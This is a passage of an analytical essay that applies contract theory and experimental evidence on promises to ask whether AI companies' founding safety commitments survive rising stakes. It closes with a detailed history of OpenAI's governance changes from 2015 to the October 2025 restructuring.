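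Real contracts shift control in this way. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. An investor might gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level. When companies performed very well, the investors kept their claim on the profits but gave up most of their control. Under the theory, investors could also gain control when a company succeeds, because a successful company can outgrow its founder. Hart suspects that contracts rarely work that way because founders would have little reason to work hard if success meant losing their jobs.

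This should encourage founders who want to keep a promise as their company grows, provided they can pay for growth out of earnings. But outsiders can check the triggers in these contracts, such as earnings or the grant of a patent. A safety commitment would need a trigger such as "the model has become dangerous", which nobody could define in advance. The founders could use a score on a named test instead, but whoever stood to lose control would then have a reason to influence the score. Hart notes a similar risk that entrepreneurs will manipulate the accounts.

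### Staff who can leave

Nobody can own a company's staff. Hart's lecture summarizes a 1994 model he developed with Moore, in which a manager borrows $100 for a project that will yield $120. Partway through, the manager threatens to quit unless the investor reduces the debt. The project is worth nothing without the manager, so if the two have equal bargaining power, they split the $120. The debt falls to $60, and an investor who foresees this will not lend.

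The staff of an AI laboratory can have the same kind of power, although no charter gives it to them. If enough of them are willing to leave together, they can bargain over anything the company does. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. Staff can use this power to defend a founding commitment, to resist the people who are supposed to enforce it, or to get higher pay.

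Staff lose much of their power as the company acquires assets that are valuable without them. Suppose the assets in Hart and Moore's project would be worth $80 in someone else's hands. The manager now adds only $40, and if the two sides split that $40 evenly, the investor gets $100 and is willing to lend. An AI company's computers, trained models and customer contracts would likewise keep some of their value if its researchers left. Hart cites the economist Raghuram Rajan's suggestion that start-ups mature partly by standardizing their work until no single person matters very much. Staff may therefore have the most power over a founding commitment while the company is young and there is still little to gain from breaking it.

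### Why limiting profit can make a promise believable

A company can also reduce what its leaders gain from breaking a promise. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofits tend to appear where the people paying can't judge what they are getting. A donor who pays a charity to feed people abroad can't easily check that the food arrived. If the charity had owners who could keep whatever it didn't spend, they would have a reason to send less. A nonprofit can't distribute its profits to the people who control it, and this non-distribution constraint makes the charity's promise easier to believe.

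The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this in 2001. The founder of a nonprofit cannot take its profits in cash but can enjoy them as perks, such as a nicer office or a lighter workload, and a dollar of perks is worth less than a dollar of cash. The founder therefore gains less from cutting quality, and customers who understand this will pay more. Even a purely selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit if the higher price makes up for the lost cash.

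The small laboratory that promised outside tests illustrates the effect. In the year of its listing, skipping the tests would gain it $12 million and cost it $9 million in future value. If its founders again dislike breaking their word as much as losing $2 million, they skip the tests, because the $12 million gain is more than the combined $11 million loss. Now suppose they can enjoy only 60 cents of every dollar the laboratory makes. The gain is then worth $7.2 million to them and the future loss $5.4 million, but they still dislike breaking their word as much as losing $2 million. They run the tests, because the $7.2 million gain is less than the combined $7.4 million loss.

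The limit on profit works here only because the founders care about something besides money. If they didn't, it would shrink the gain and the loss in the same proportion and leave their decision unchanged. The limit also offers less protection as the stakes grow. If the gain and the loss both rise a hundredfold while the founders' reluctance stays the same, the gain of $720 million exceeds the combined $542 million for the loss and their reluctance, so they skip the tests.

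Hart doubts that running a private prison as a nonprofit would fully solve the problem of hiring cheap guards, because the prison could use the savings to raise salaries. An AI nonprofit has the same weakness if its leaders can take the gains as high pay or as shares in a business the nonprofit owns. The 60 cents on the dollar in the example would then rise toward a full dollar.

Competition can protect quality without a limit on profit if customers notice when quality falls. Hart thinks competition may work fairly well for schools and hospitals but finds it hard to imagine for prisons. Customers can tell whether an AI model writes good software, but few could tell whether its maker skipped a safety test, and the people harmed might not be customers.

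The main drawback of a nonprofit is that it cannot sell investors a share of its profits. It can borrow or ask for gifts, but a laboratory that needs $120 million and can promise to repay only $100 million must find a donor for the other $20 million. The ban on sharing profits with investors makes the laboratory's promise believable, but it also makes raising money harder, which matters more as costs rise.

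### Choosing who should decide

"Relational Adaptation", an unpublished paper last revised in 2011, combines the theory of control with the theory of self-enforcing promises. In *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022) describe how they came to write it. They interviewed people who negotiate alliances between companies, including a Merck executive who said that in the best deals "we put the contract in a drawer and build a relationship on top". In the paper's model, a formal contract settles who makes each decision, while an informal agreement covers how they should make it.

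The informal agreement can last only if

T ≤ (V − V₀)/r

T is now the largest total temptation, which is the sum of what each party would gain by breaking the agreement, in the situation where that sum is highest. V is the total value of the agreement to the parties each year, V₀ is the total they would get each year without trust, and r is the interest rate. In this model the right-hand side is the same whoever has control, so the best control structure for a given agreement is the one that minimizes T.

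Suppose a laboratory's investors and its safety board agree to delay a release if tests reveal a serious danger and to go ahead if the concern is minor. If the investors decide, they are most tempted to break the agreement when the danger is serious, because releasing anyway would gain them $40 million. If the board decides, it is most tempted to break the agreement when the concern is minor, because delaying would give its members peace of mind they value at $10 million. If the future value of the agreement is $25 million, the investors would break it and the board would keep it.

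The board's members have less to gain than the investors from breaking this agreement, so they don't have to be more honest to keep it. As the company grows, the investors' gain from breaking it may rise to $400 million, while the board's hardly changes unless its members also own shares. If the future value of the agreement were only $5 million, it would fail under either group. The founders would then have to ask which would do less damage without any agreement, investors who release everything or a board that delays everything.

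The board must also actually hold the power to decide. Gibbons and colleagues argue that inside an organization a subordinate's decision rights are "loaned, not owned", because a superior can take them back. A chief executive who can overrule or dissolve a safety team has control, so the chief executive's temptation is the one that counts.

As a rough guide, Gibbons and colleagues suggest choosing the structure that, without any informal agreement, would come closest to the behavior the parties want. Promises can improve on selfish behavior, but they can't make people under one structure act exactly as they would under another. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) proved an early version of this limit in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, for firms that try to copy market incentives. By the same logic, investors in control can't credibly promise to decide exactly as an independent board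 would, because if they broke the promise, the parties could hand control to the board and lose nothing.

This reasoning assumes that after a breach the parties reallocate control in whatever way is then best for them jointly. But investors who have just broken an agreement with a safety board may prefer to keep control. If they do, what happens after a breach depends on who had control before it, and reducing the temptation to breach is no longer the only consideration.

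A decent fallback can undermine an agreement about control, just as a decent pay formula can undermine the promise of a bonus. If a new regulation would prevent the worst releases anyway, the future value of the laboratory's agreement might fall from $25 million to $8 million, and even the board would then break it. The regulation might still be worth having, but only if its benefits exceeded the value of the agreement it displaced.

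### Written guiding principles

Founders may be able to write down how to decide cases they cannot spell out in advance. *Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2023) proposes adding guiding principles to formal contracts. It concentrates on loyalty, which means treating the other side's interests as comparable to one's own, and equity, which means seeking proportionate outcomes. Its running example is a health authority and a group of hospital doctors whose workload rises unexpectedly.

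They don't think the two sides can simply renegotiate when this happens. Each tends to believe the outcome it prefers is the fair one, and people resent paying for something they think they are already owed. Those who feel cheated may retaliate by "shading", or doing less than their best work without breaching the contract.

Suppose a laboratory's staff want to delay a release for extra tests that nobody had foreseen. The delay would cost the company $6 million and be worth $8 million to the staff. The company believes it owes them nothing and refuses, forgoing a net gain of $2 million. The staff feel they have lost $8 million, and if their half-hearted work then costs the company half that amount, or $4 million, the total loss is $6 million.

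Now suppose that written principles lead each side to give the other's interests half as much weight as its own. If both sides also moderately dislike lopsided outcomes, Frydlinger and Hart's formulas imply that the company would grant a quarter of the delay, while the staff would consider about 84% of it fair. They would still disagree, but the total loss would fall to about $3.9 million.

Frydlinger and Hart assume, rather than prove, that writing principles into a contract makes people care more about each other's interests, and this is the weak point in their argument. They support the assumption with cases of companies using the approach, which Frydlinger helped to develop. *Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021) studies a related question, using a trading game to compare broad principles with specific rules as ways to prepare for unforeseen change.

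Guiding principles also don't change who has control. The company in the example still decides how long to delay, and it gives the staff less than they consider fair. The staff can retaliate, but the public can't, and had no part in negotiating the principles. A mission statement may therefore do more to settle disputes between a company and its researchers than to protect outsiders.

### The problem of renegotiation

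People can undo almost any control structure if everyone whose consent is required agrees. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and pay each other will reach the same efficient decision no matter who starts with control. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a related objection in 1999, describing contracts that would penalize false statements so effectively that ownership would no longer matter. Hart concedes that fully rational parties would use such contracts, but he knows of no one who has and concludes that people are not fully rational.

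Bargaining can also undo a founding commitment while benefiting both founders and investors. In the $80 million project, investors would gain $50 million by taking control from the founders, who would want at least $60 million to give it up, so there is no deal. If the company grows until investor control would earn an extra $550 million, and the founders still value the mission at $60 million, both sides benefit from any price between those two sums, and the founders sell. The staff and donors who relied on the founders have no say and may get nothing.

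Control structures still matter because they determine whose consent a change requires and how hard that consent is to get. Founders who hold control can sell it once the price is high enough. A trustee who is barred from accepting payment is harder to buy out, though people can still persuade, pressure or replace that trustee.

### Four questions to ask of any safeguard

The theory suggests four questions for judging whether a safeguard will hold as a company becomes more valuable.

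1. **Whose temptation does it lower?** It should lower the temptation of whoever would actually decide to break the commitment. Limiting what investors can earn, for example, does little to restrain a chief executive who mainly wants to beat a rival.
2. **Who can amend it?** The power to amend a safeguard is a form of control. If the people it is meant to restrain can change it by themselves, they can remove it when the temptation is strongest. But if nobody can change it, the company is stuck with its founders' mistakes.
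3. **Who can enforce it?** Someone has to be able to notice a breach, have the legal right to act, and be willing to bear the cost. A safeguard that depends on information only the company has may fail even if its wording is strict.
4. **Does it require action or only permit it?** A right to veto a decision or dismiss a director makes no difference if its holder never uses it, and the holder may be tempted to avoid a costly fight. A duty to act depends less on the holder's courage, but the founders must then define in advance what triggers it, and for AI safety that is often what they cannot do.

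## Experiments and trade records on promises under rising stakes

As an AI company becomes more valuable, it would gain more by breaking a founding commitment, often far more than anyone expected when it made the commitment. It also faces more rivals for customers, staff and investors. Larger gains, unexpected gains and more competition tend to arrive together in the AI industry, but economists have studied them separately and got different results.

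### Cooperation without a court

According to the theory, people keep unenforceable promises because breaking them would end a valuable relationship. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, tested this in an experimental market where no third party enforced contracts. Participants voluntarily formed long-term relationships, began the vast majority of trades with private offers, and shared the gains equally. When one side delivered low effort or bad quality, the other ended the relationship, a threat that strongly affected behavior. Successful relationships combined high effort with generous terms.

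Generous terms help because they raise R. A laboratory gets such terms when its researchers accept low pay for the sake of its mission, and it has less reason to keep its word once it pays what any rival would.

### A larger prize

At the end of each episode of the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that person took all of it, and if both stole, neither got anything. They could talk before choosing, but nothing they said was binding.

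*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analyzed the decisions of 574 contestants who made this choice in 287 episodes from 2007 to 2009. The jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150, with a median of £4,300, or about eleven weeks of median British pay. The contestants had never met before the show, so R was close to zero. The game therefore tests what keeps people honest when a relationship has no future, such as conscience or the wish to look decent in front of millions of viewers.

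Overall, 53% of contestants split. The share was 73% for jackpots up to £500 and fell to about 45% for larger ones, with no clear further decline above £1,500.

Nearly half of the contestants playing for large sums still split, even though the largest jackpot was more than sixty times £1,500. If each contestant's reluctance to steal were worth a fixed number of pounds, cooperation would have kept falling as the jackpot grew, so for some of them the reluctance may have grown with the money. Another possible explanation is that stealing pays only if the other person splits. Contestants who expected the other person to steal would win nothing either way, so they could split to look nice on television without giving up any money.

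Contestants also judged the jackpot against what it might have been. The host announced the largest possible jackpot before a random draw determined the actual one. In the earliest episodes, doubling that maximum raised the estimated chance of cooperation by more than 12 percentage points, even when the actual jackpot was the same. The effect faded once contestants had seen enough episodes to know what to expect. Van den Assem and colleagues call the effect "big peanuts", because a few hundred pounds, a large sum in any laboratory experiment, seemed to contestants too little to be worth stealing.

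A similar effect could protect some founding commitments. A $5 million safety test is a serious expense for a small laboratory, but a company worth hundreds of billions may keep paying for it without much thought. Commitments whose cost grows with the company, such as a limit on investors' returns, would be most at risk.

People who cooperate when small sums are at stake may not do so when the sums are larger. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game with much the same conflict as *Golden Balls*, for 1,000 yen. They also played versions with low, medium and high stakes, and the table shows how often they cooperated in each.

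| Behavior in the 1,000-yen game | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated fully (40 people) | 90% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Did not cooperate at all (151 people) | 71.5% | 49% | 24.5% |

A minority of participants cooperated at almost any stake, while most of those who refused to cooperate when 1,000 yen was at stake did cooperate when little money was at stake. The two groups looked fairly similar at low stakes, so founders who behave well while their company is small may belong to either. But the high stake was only about 1,500 yen, so the experiment can't show how the first group would behave if a fortune were at stake.

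The evidence that larger prizes reduce cooperation is mixed. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, also found that *Golden Balls* contestants cooperated less when the stakes were larger. But their 286 contestants came from the show's first three series, so this is a second analysis of overlapping data, not a replication. Stakes made almost no difference on an American show with a similar final, and contestants on a Dutch one cooperated more as the stakes rose. Van den Assem and colleagues review earlier work and say that experiments have generally found no effect of stakes, even when the stakes were worth several months' wages.

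### Which promises predict cooperation

About half of the *Golden Balls* contestants explicitly promised to split, and those who did were 31 percentage points more likely to split than the others. No other factor predicted cooperation as reliably. Promising may not have caused the cooperation, since people who already intended to split may have been more willing to promise. Contestants were no more likely to split with someone who had promised than with someone who hadn't.

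Contestants' sincere intentions only moderately predicted what they did. They stated these intentions before the game in private interviews that their opponents never heard, so they had no strategic reason to lie. Of the 68 in Burton-Chellew and West's sample who said they would split, 21 later stole. Of the 80 who said they would steal, 23 later split. If three in ten people change their minds during one game, a founder's initial sincerity is weak protection for a commitment over a decade.

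Contestants were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show, although only 28 were in that position. Van den Assem and colleagues found that lies in earlier rounds made no difference, perhaps because contestants regarded lying as part of the game, like bluffing in poker. Burton-Chellew and West, however, found that one type of lie did reduce an opponent's cooperation. If people in an industry come to regard safety pledges as bluffing, a company that breaks one will lose little trust.

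The wording of a promise also matters. In *Malleable Lies* (2019), Turmunkh and colleagues sorted statements on a high-stakes show of this kind by whether they were explicit and whether they were conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional, "You can trust me" is implicit, and "I'll split if you do" is conditional. Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to cooperate. The researchers propose that people dislike lying, so those who plan to steal prefer words they can later defend as true.

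OpenAI's original promise to open source its technology "when applicable" is a conditional promise of this type. But lawyers routinely add such qualifiers whatever their clients intend, so the wording of a corporate charter is weaker evidence of its founders' plans than a contestant's choice of words is of the contestant's plans.

Promises that people volunteer predict their behavior better than promises they are asked to make. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) reports that 40% of players on the Dutch show volunteered a promise to cooperate, and that they were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who didn't. Promises made at the presenter's request did not predict what players would do. Similarly, a commitment that an AI company volunteers may predict its behavior better than one it signs at a government's request.

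Asking for promises may still be worthwhile. In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) ran an online experiment in which five players produced a surplus only if they kept up a chain of cooperation. When the rules required a costless, non-binding promise, players cooperated substantially more and were more likely to complete the chain. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a promise that everyone has to make may improve behavior even though it can't reveal who is trustworthy.

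### Rules, principles and a changed game

Founding commitments have to survive changes that nobody foresaw. Gibbons and colleagues designed a trading game that reproduces this problem on a small scale. They assigned 242 participants to 121 fixed buyer-seller pairs. In every round, the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10 while the buyer chose a price. The pairs knew how the first five rounds would work and that the game would then change, but they didn't know how it would change. Each pair had fifteen minutes at the start to chat and write a non-binding agreement covering the whole game.

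At first, top quality cost the seller 40 points and was worth 100 to the buyer, so a pair could adopt the rule "quality 10, price 70", which gave each side 30 points. After the change, top quality was worth 200 to the buyer, so the old rule would give the buyer 130 points and the seller still only 30. In each later round, the buyer also had a one-in-three chance of an outside offer worth 160 points, and could drop the seller to take it. The rule did not cover these changes, but the pair could still have applied a principle such as "we share the gains equally".

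Sixty pairs received no advice about what to write. Of these, 30% agreed on a principle as well as a rule, and all but one of the rest agreed on only a rule. The two groups earned similar amounts before the change. Afterward, pairs with a principle earned an average of 1,752 points out of a possible 1,920, while pairs with only a rule earned 1,348.

Partners who had a principle were more willing to do what they themselves thought their agreement required in the new situation, but they were no more likely to agree on what that was. Their advantage therefore seems to have come more from commitment to the agreement than from a shared understanding of it.

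To test whether principles caused the better results, Gibbons and colleagues suggested that the other 61 pairs think about general principles. More of these pairs then wrote one down, and more reached top quality immediately after the change. But some buyers paid less than their sellers expected, which led to conflict, and the pairs earned no more in the long run.

Pairs that thought of a principle unprompted may have been better partners to begin with. That possibility weakens the case for Frydlinger and Hart's written guiding principles and suggests that a better mission statement alone can't make a company's founding commitment last. The prompted pairs coordinated on what the seller should deliver but not on what the buyer should pay. Founders who agree on a safety standard could fail in the same way if they never settle who will bear its cost.

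### A surprise in the price

Economists can measure the temptation that coffee mills sometimes face to default on their contracts. Before the harvest, a mill agrees to sell its coffee to a foreign buyer, and a lender advances it money against that sale. The mill then buys coffee from farmers, processes it and ships it, and the buyer repays the lender. The contracts are formal, but courts and arbitrators typically don't enforce them when a mill defaults.

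*Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (Blouin and Macchiavello, 2019) examines 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Some of the mills' sales contracts fixed the price at signing, and others tied it to the world price at delivery. If the world price jumped before delivery, only a mill with a fixed price could gain by selling to someone else. The study measured unexpected price changes by comparing the market price at delivery with the futures price at signing, which reflects what traders expected. When the price rose 10% more than expected, defaults on fixed-price contracts increased by almost 3 percentage points, while defaults on the other contracts did not increase.

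A mill may default because it can't deliver, not because it would rather sell elsewhere. For example, a price jump during the harvest can raise what the mill pays farmers. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked separately at deliveries due after the harvest, when mills had already paid their farmers. Mills with fixed-price contracts were about 12 percentage points more likely to default when delivery was due the week after a sudden price rise rather than the week before. Together, the two tests imply that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to. Because the data came from the lender, the main measure of default was a loan that was very late or never repaid, but broader measures gave similar results.

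Blouin and Macchiavello also estimated that a mill's good relations with its buyer and lender were worth, at the median, 44% of the contract's value. This figure covers everything the mill stood to lose in the future, R × δ/(1 − δ), not just one year's loss. Under the simple condition for keeping a promise, a mill in this position that meant to repay its loan anyway would deliver until the market price was about 44% above the contract price.

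Mills that defaulted were less likely to get another loan from the same lender, especially if they defaulted after an unexpected price rise, which suggests that lenders punished opportunism more than bad luck. But years later, essentially all of the defaulting mills were still in business, though no longer working with that lender.

Shocks don't always damage relationships. Blouin and Macchiavello cite a 2015 study by Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria, who found that Kenyan flower exporters tried to protect valuable relationships with foreign buyers when a shock cut their supply.

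The coffee results concern unexpected price rises, rather than large ones. If everyone had expected the rise, the contract price could have reflected it, and the mill would have had no new reason to default. An AI company that makes a commitment when it is already worth a trillion dollars may therefore be more likely to keep it than one that made the same commitment as a small nonprofit, because the larger company's founders know what they are giving up.

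Buyers and mills also choose contracts according to how much they trust each other. If the relationship is valuable enough, they fix the price, which protects the mill when market prices fall. Otherwise they tie the price to the market, which removes the temptation to default but leaves the mill without that protection. Strategic defaults therefore show up in the more valuable relationships, because those are the ones with fixed prices. Similarly, an AI company that has broken many promises may have made more promises than a company that has broken none.

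Distrust is costly even when nobody defaults. By Blouin and Macchiavello's estimate, the median mill would produce 19.7% more if contracts were perfectly enforceable.

A founding commitment is like a fixed-price contract, because its terms stay the same while the reward for breaking it changes. A company could instead tie its promise to the market, for example by pledging to be as careful as its rivals. It would then have little reason to break the promise, but the public would lose protection whenever the rivals became careless.

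### More competitors

In theory, more competition for a party's services should weaken its promises, because its partners become easier to replace. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, tested this in an experimental market where demand for agents exceeded supply. No contract could specify how hard the agents worked. Compared with the earlier experiment, competition for agents did not make informal agreements any less effective at sustaining high effort.

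This result is encouraging for an AI company that investors and customers are competing to deal with, because its position is similar to that of those agents. But the result covers only shirking, which an agent can gain from without finding a new partner. A mill that breaks a contract to get a higher price needs another buyer, and Blouin and Macchiavello point out that market structure affects these two kinds of breach differently. Skipping a safety test is like shirking, but accepting a customer the founders had ruled out is more like selling coffee promised to someone else, and it becomes more tempting as more such customers make offers.

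The experiment also varied competition for the agents, the people whose effort was in question. In a race between AI laboratories, those who made the promises compete with each other, so the finding about agents doesn't show how promises hold up under that pressure.

### From coffee mills to AI companies

These results could still apply to AI despite the huge sums at stake, because the theory depends on the ratio of T to R, and *Golden Balls* contestants also judged money by comparison. A bigger problem is that no study combines a very large change in stakes with a lasting relationship. The largest jackpot on the show was about 35,000 times the smallest, but the contestants had no lasting relationship. Coffee mills have one with their partners, but a 10% surprise in the price is tiny compared with the growth of a successful AI company.

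The promises also last for different lengths of time. A mill has to deliver by an agreed date within months. Players in the trading game kept the same partner for 17 rounds. A founding commitment has no delivery date, so a company can weaken it a little each year without missing a deadline.

A coffee mill deals with one buyer and one lender, either of which can cut it off, whereas an AI company has made its promise to thousands of people. An employee who resigns in protest bears the whole loss from leaving, while everyone who relied on the promise shares any benefit, so most will be tempted to leave the protest to someone else. OpenAI's staff did act together in 2023, but to bring back a chief executive rather than to enforce a safety commitment. Coffee mills stayed in business after losing a lender, so losing one group of disappointed supporters is unlikely to ruin an AI company that has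 many others.

Broken promises are much easier to see in these studies than in AI. Buyers know whether the coffee arrived, and contestants find out at once whether the other person stole. Staff and the public may never learn that a company cut back its safety work, so informal promises about safety should be weaker than promises to deliver coffee.

A company's motives are also hard to judge. Blouin and Macchiavello could distinguish coffee mills that were unwilling to deliver from those that were unable to, because costs were already settled by the end of the harvest. An AI boom raises both the reward for breaking a commitment and the cost of staying competitive, so outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that it had no choice. But they shouldn't assume it is lying, since roughly half of the defaults on fixed-price coffee contracts were not strategic.

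These studies have no real counterpart to belief in a mission. No contestant on *Golden Balls* could steal the jackpot for the other contestant's good, but a founder can sincerely believe that breaking a commitment serves the mission. A founder can also refuse, for the mission's sake, an offer that a coffee mill would accept. The trade records are therefore a better guide to the behavior of investors, and of staff who joined for the stock, than to that of founders who care about the mission. As a company's value rises, it tends to have more investors and more staff who joined for the stock.

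## OpenAI: from nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice since 2015, and each time its leaders wanted more money than the existing form could bring in. The main steps were these:

| Date | Money at stake | Commitment | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | $1 billion in pledged gifts | Research for humanity's benefit, free of investors | State attorneys general, perhaps donors |
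| April 2018 | Gifts only, and not enough of them | The Charter, with its promise to help a safer rival | Nobody |
| March 2019 | Billions needed for computers | The mission comes before investors' profits | The nonprofit's board, attorneys general |
| July 2023 | A company worth nearly $30 billion | A fifth of its computing power for alignment research | Nobody outside the company |
| November 2023 | About $86 billion | A board that can dismiss the chief executive | The board itself |
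| October 2025 | About $500 billion | Nonprofit control, above all over safety | The nonprofit's board, two attorneys general |

### The founding plan

In June 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for an AI laboratory. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed. The two men couldn't define the good of the world in advance, so they tried to settle who would hold the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the plan left open.

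Altman also proposed giving researchers shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. This would have kept their temptation low however valuable the technology became, but OpenAI's staff eventually received stakes in OpenAI instead.

The laboratory opened that December with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Donors had pledged $1 billion but paid less than a fifth of it. When the founders discussed a for-profit version in 2017, they fell out over who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

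### The Charter

Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, which includes a promise few businesses would make. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

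OpenAI gave up nothing in 2018 by promising to help a rival that shared its values, when it had no product and no investors. It would have to keep the promise near the end of a race, when the temptation to break it is highest and the company has least reason to care about later years. OpenAI would also judge for itself which rivals share its values, so it could decline to help any of them without amending the promise.

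OpenAI loosened an older commitment to openness in its Charter, warning that safety concerns would lead it to publish less research. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016 to expect this, and Musk had replied "Yup". OpenAI also drew on comments from people inside and outside the laboratory when it wrote the Charter. This makes the change close to an agreed revision, although researchers elsewhere who had counted on the openness had no say in it.

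### The for-profit arm

By March 2019 OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff. It set up a for-profit partnership that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

Two of the partnership's terms addressed the temptation to put profit before the mission. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the business, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and staff also signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The people with the final say therefore had the least to gain from breaking the commitment, as they should under Gibbons, Baker and Murphy's model of control.

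Staff and investors consented to the new structure by signing. Musk saw drafts, but perhaps not the most important details, and donors had given money to a charity with no investors. The change was modest because the nonprofit kept full legal control, but it still eroded the founding commitment to donors whom OpenAI did not ask.

### A fifth of the computers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months investors valued the company at nearly $30 billion. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI said it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years.

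The promise specified an amount and a time limit, but no outsider could check how the company allocated its computing power. In May 2024, people familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received anything close to its share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike and Sutskever resigned that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year program.

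The wording gave OpenAI some leeway. The promised fifth was of its computing power in July 2023, which became a smaller part of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI could also have delivered most of it near the end of the promised period. Instead, it closed the team. If the reports are right, this was a breach, and the clearest in OpenAI's history. Breaking the promise benefited OpenAI financially every year, because it freed computers to serve paying customers.

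### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Of the four, only Sutskever worked for the company. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, held no stake in it.

Altman's dismissal put in doubt an imminent sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. More than 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

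Staff who quit usually lose access to the computers and models they work with, but Microsoft could provide OpenAI's staff with replacements for both. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, ran the data centers in which OpenAI trained its models, and held a license to much of the technology. It had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Within three days, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

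The directors still had all their legal rights. But if they held firm, they would control a company with hardly any staff, while the employees who had left continued the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred to give in. Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Fortune (2024) described the three who left as the directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

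The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board acted because its relationship with Altman had broken down and it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

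OpenAI did not publish the full review. Toner said later in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, trust and safety are hard to separate, because part-time directors can't supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

The consent test is uncomfortable to apply here. Almost all the staff, who had relied on the founding commitment more than most people, demanded the change, but they had also been about to sell shares. The promise that failed, that people with no money at stake could overrule people who had a lot, was mainly made to outsiders, and nobody spoke for the public during those five days. Altman had said publicly that June that it was important for the board to be able to fire him.

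### The plan to leave the nonprofit

Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left during 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish.

In its exit agreements, the company had also threatened to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticize it. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024 after the press reported it. Such terms weaken informal promises because the people best placed to recognize a breach could lose money by mentioning it. In a letter from Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposes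 on its own suppliers.

In 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Investors wanted a conventional company and made some of their funding conditional on getting one. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese group SoftBank. OpenAI's leaders had agreed to that deadline, which meant that keeping the old structure would cost the company billions of dollars.

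Former employees told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit that the company was betraying the mission that had attracted them. Several also signed an open letter against the plan. OpenAI (2025) replied to another petition in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, saying that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. In 2025, OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control. The change followed what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

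### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, removing the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest.

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) contains these terms, besides the 21 days' notice and the annual report, and Delaware's are nearly the same:

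- The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N, and it can also remove them.
- The corporation needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, or create stock that lets anyone else vote on directors.
- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
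- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and must approve the corporation's actions on safety. It can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
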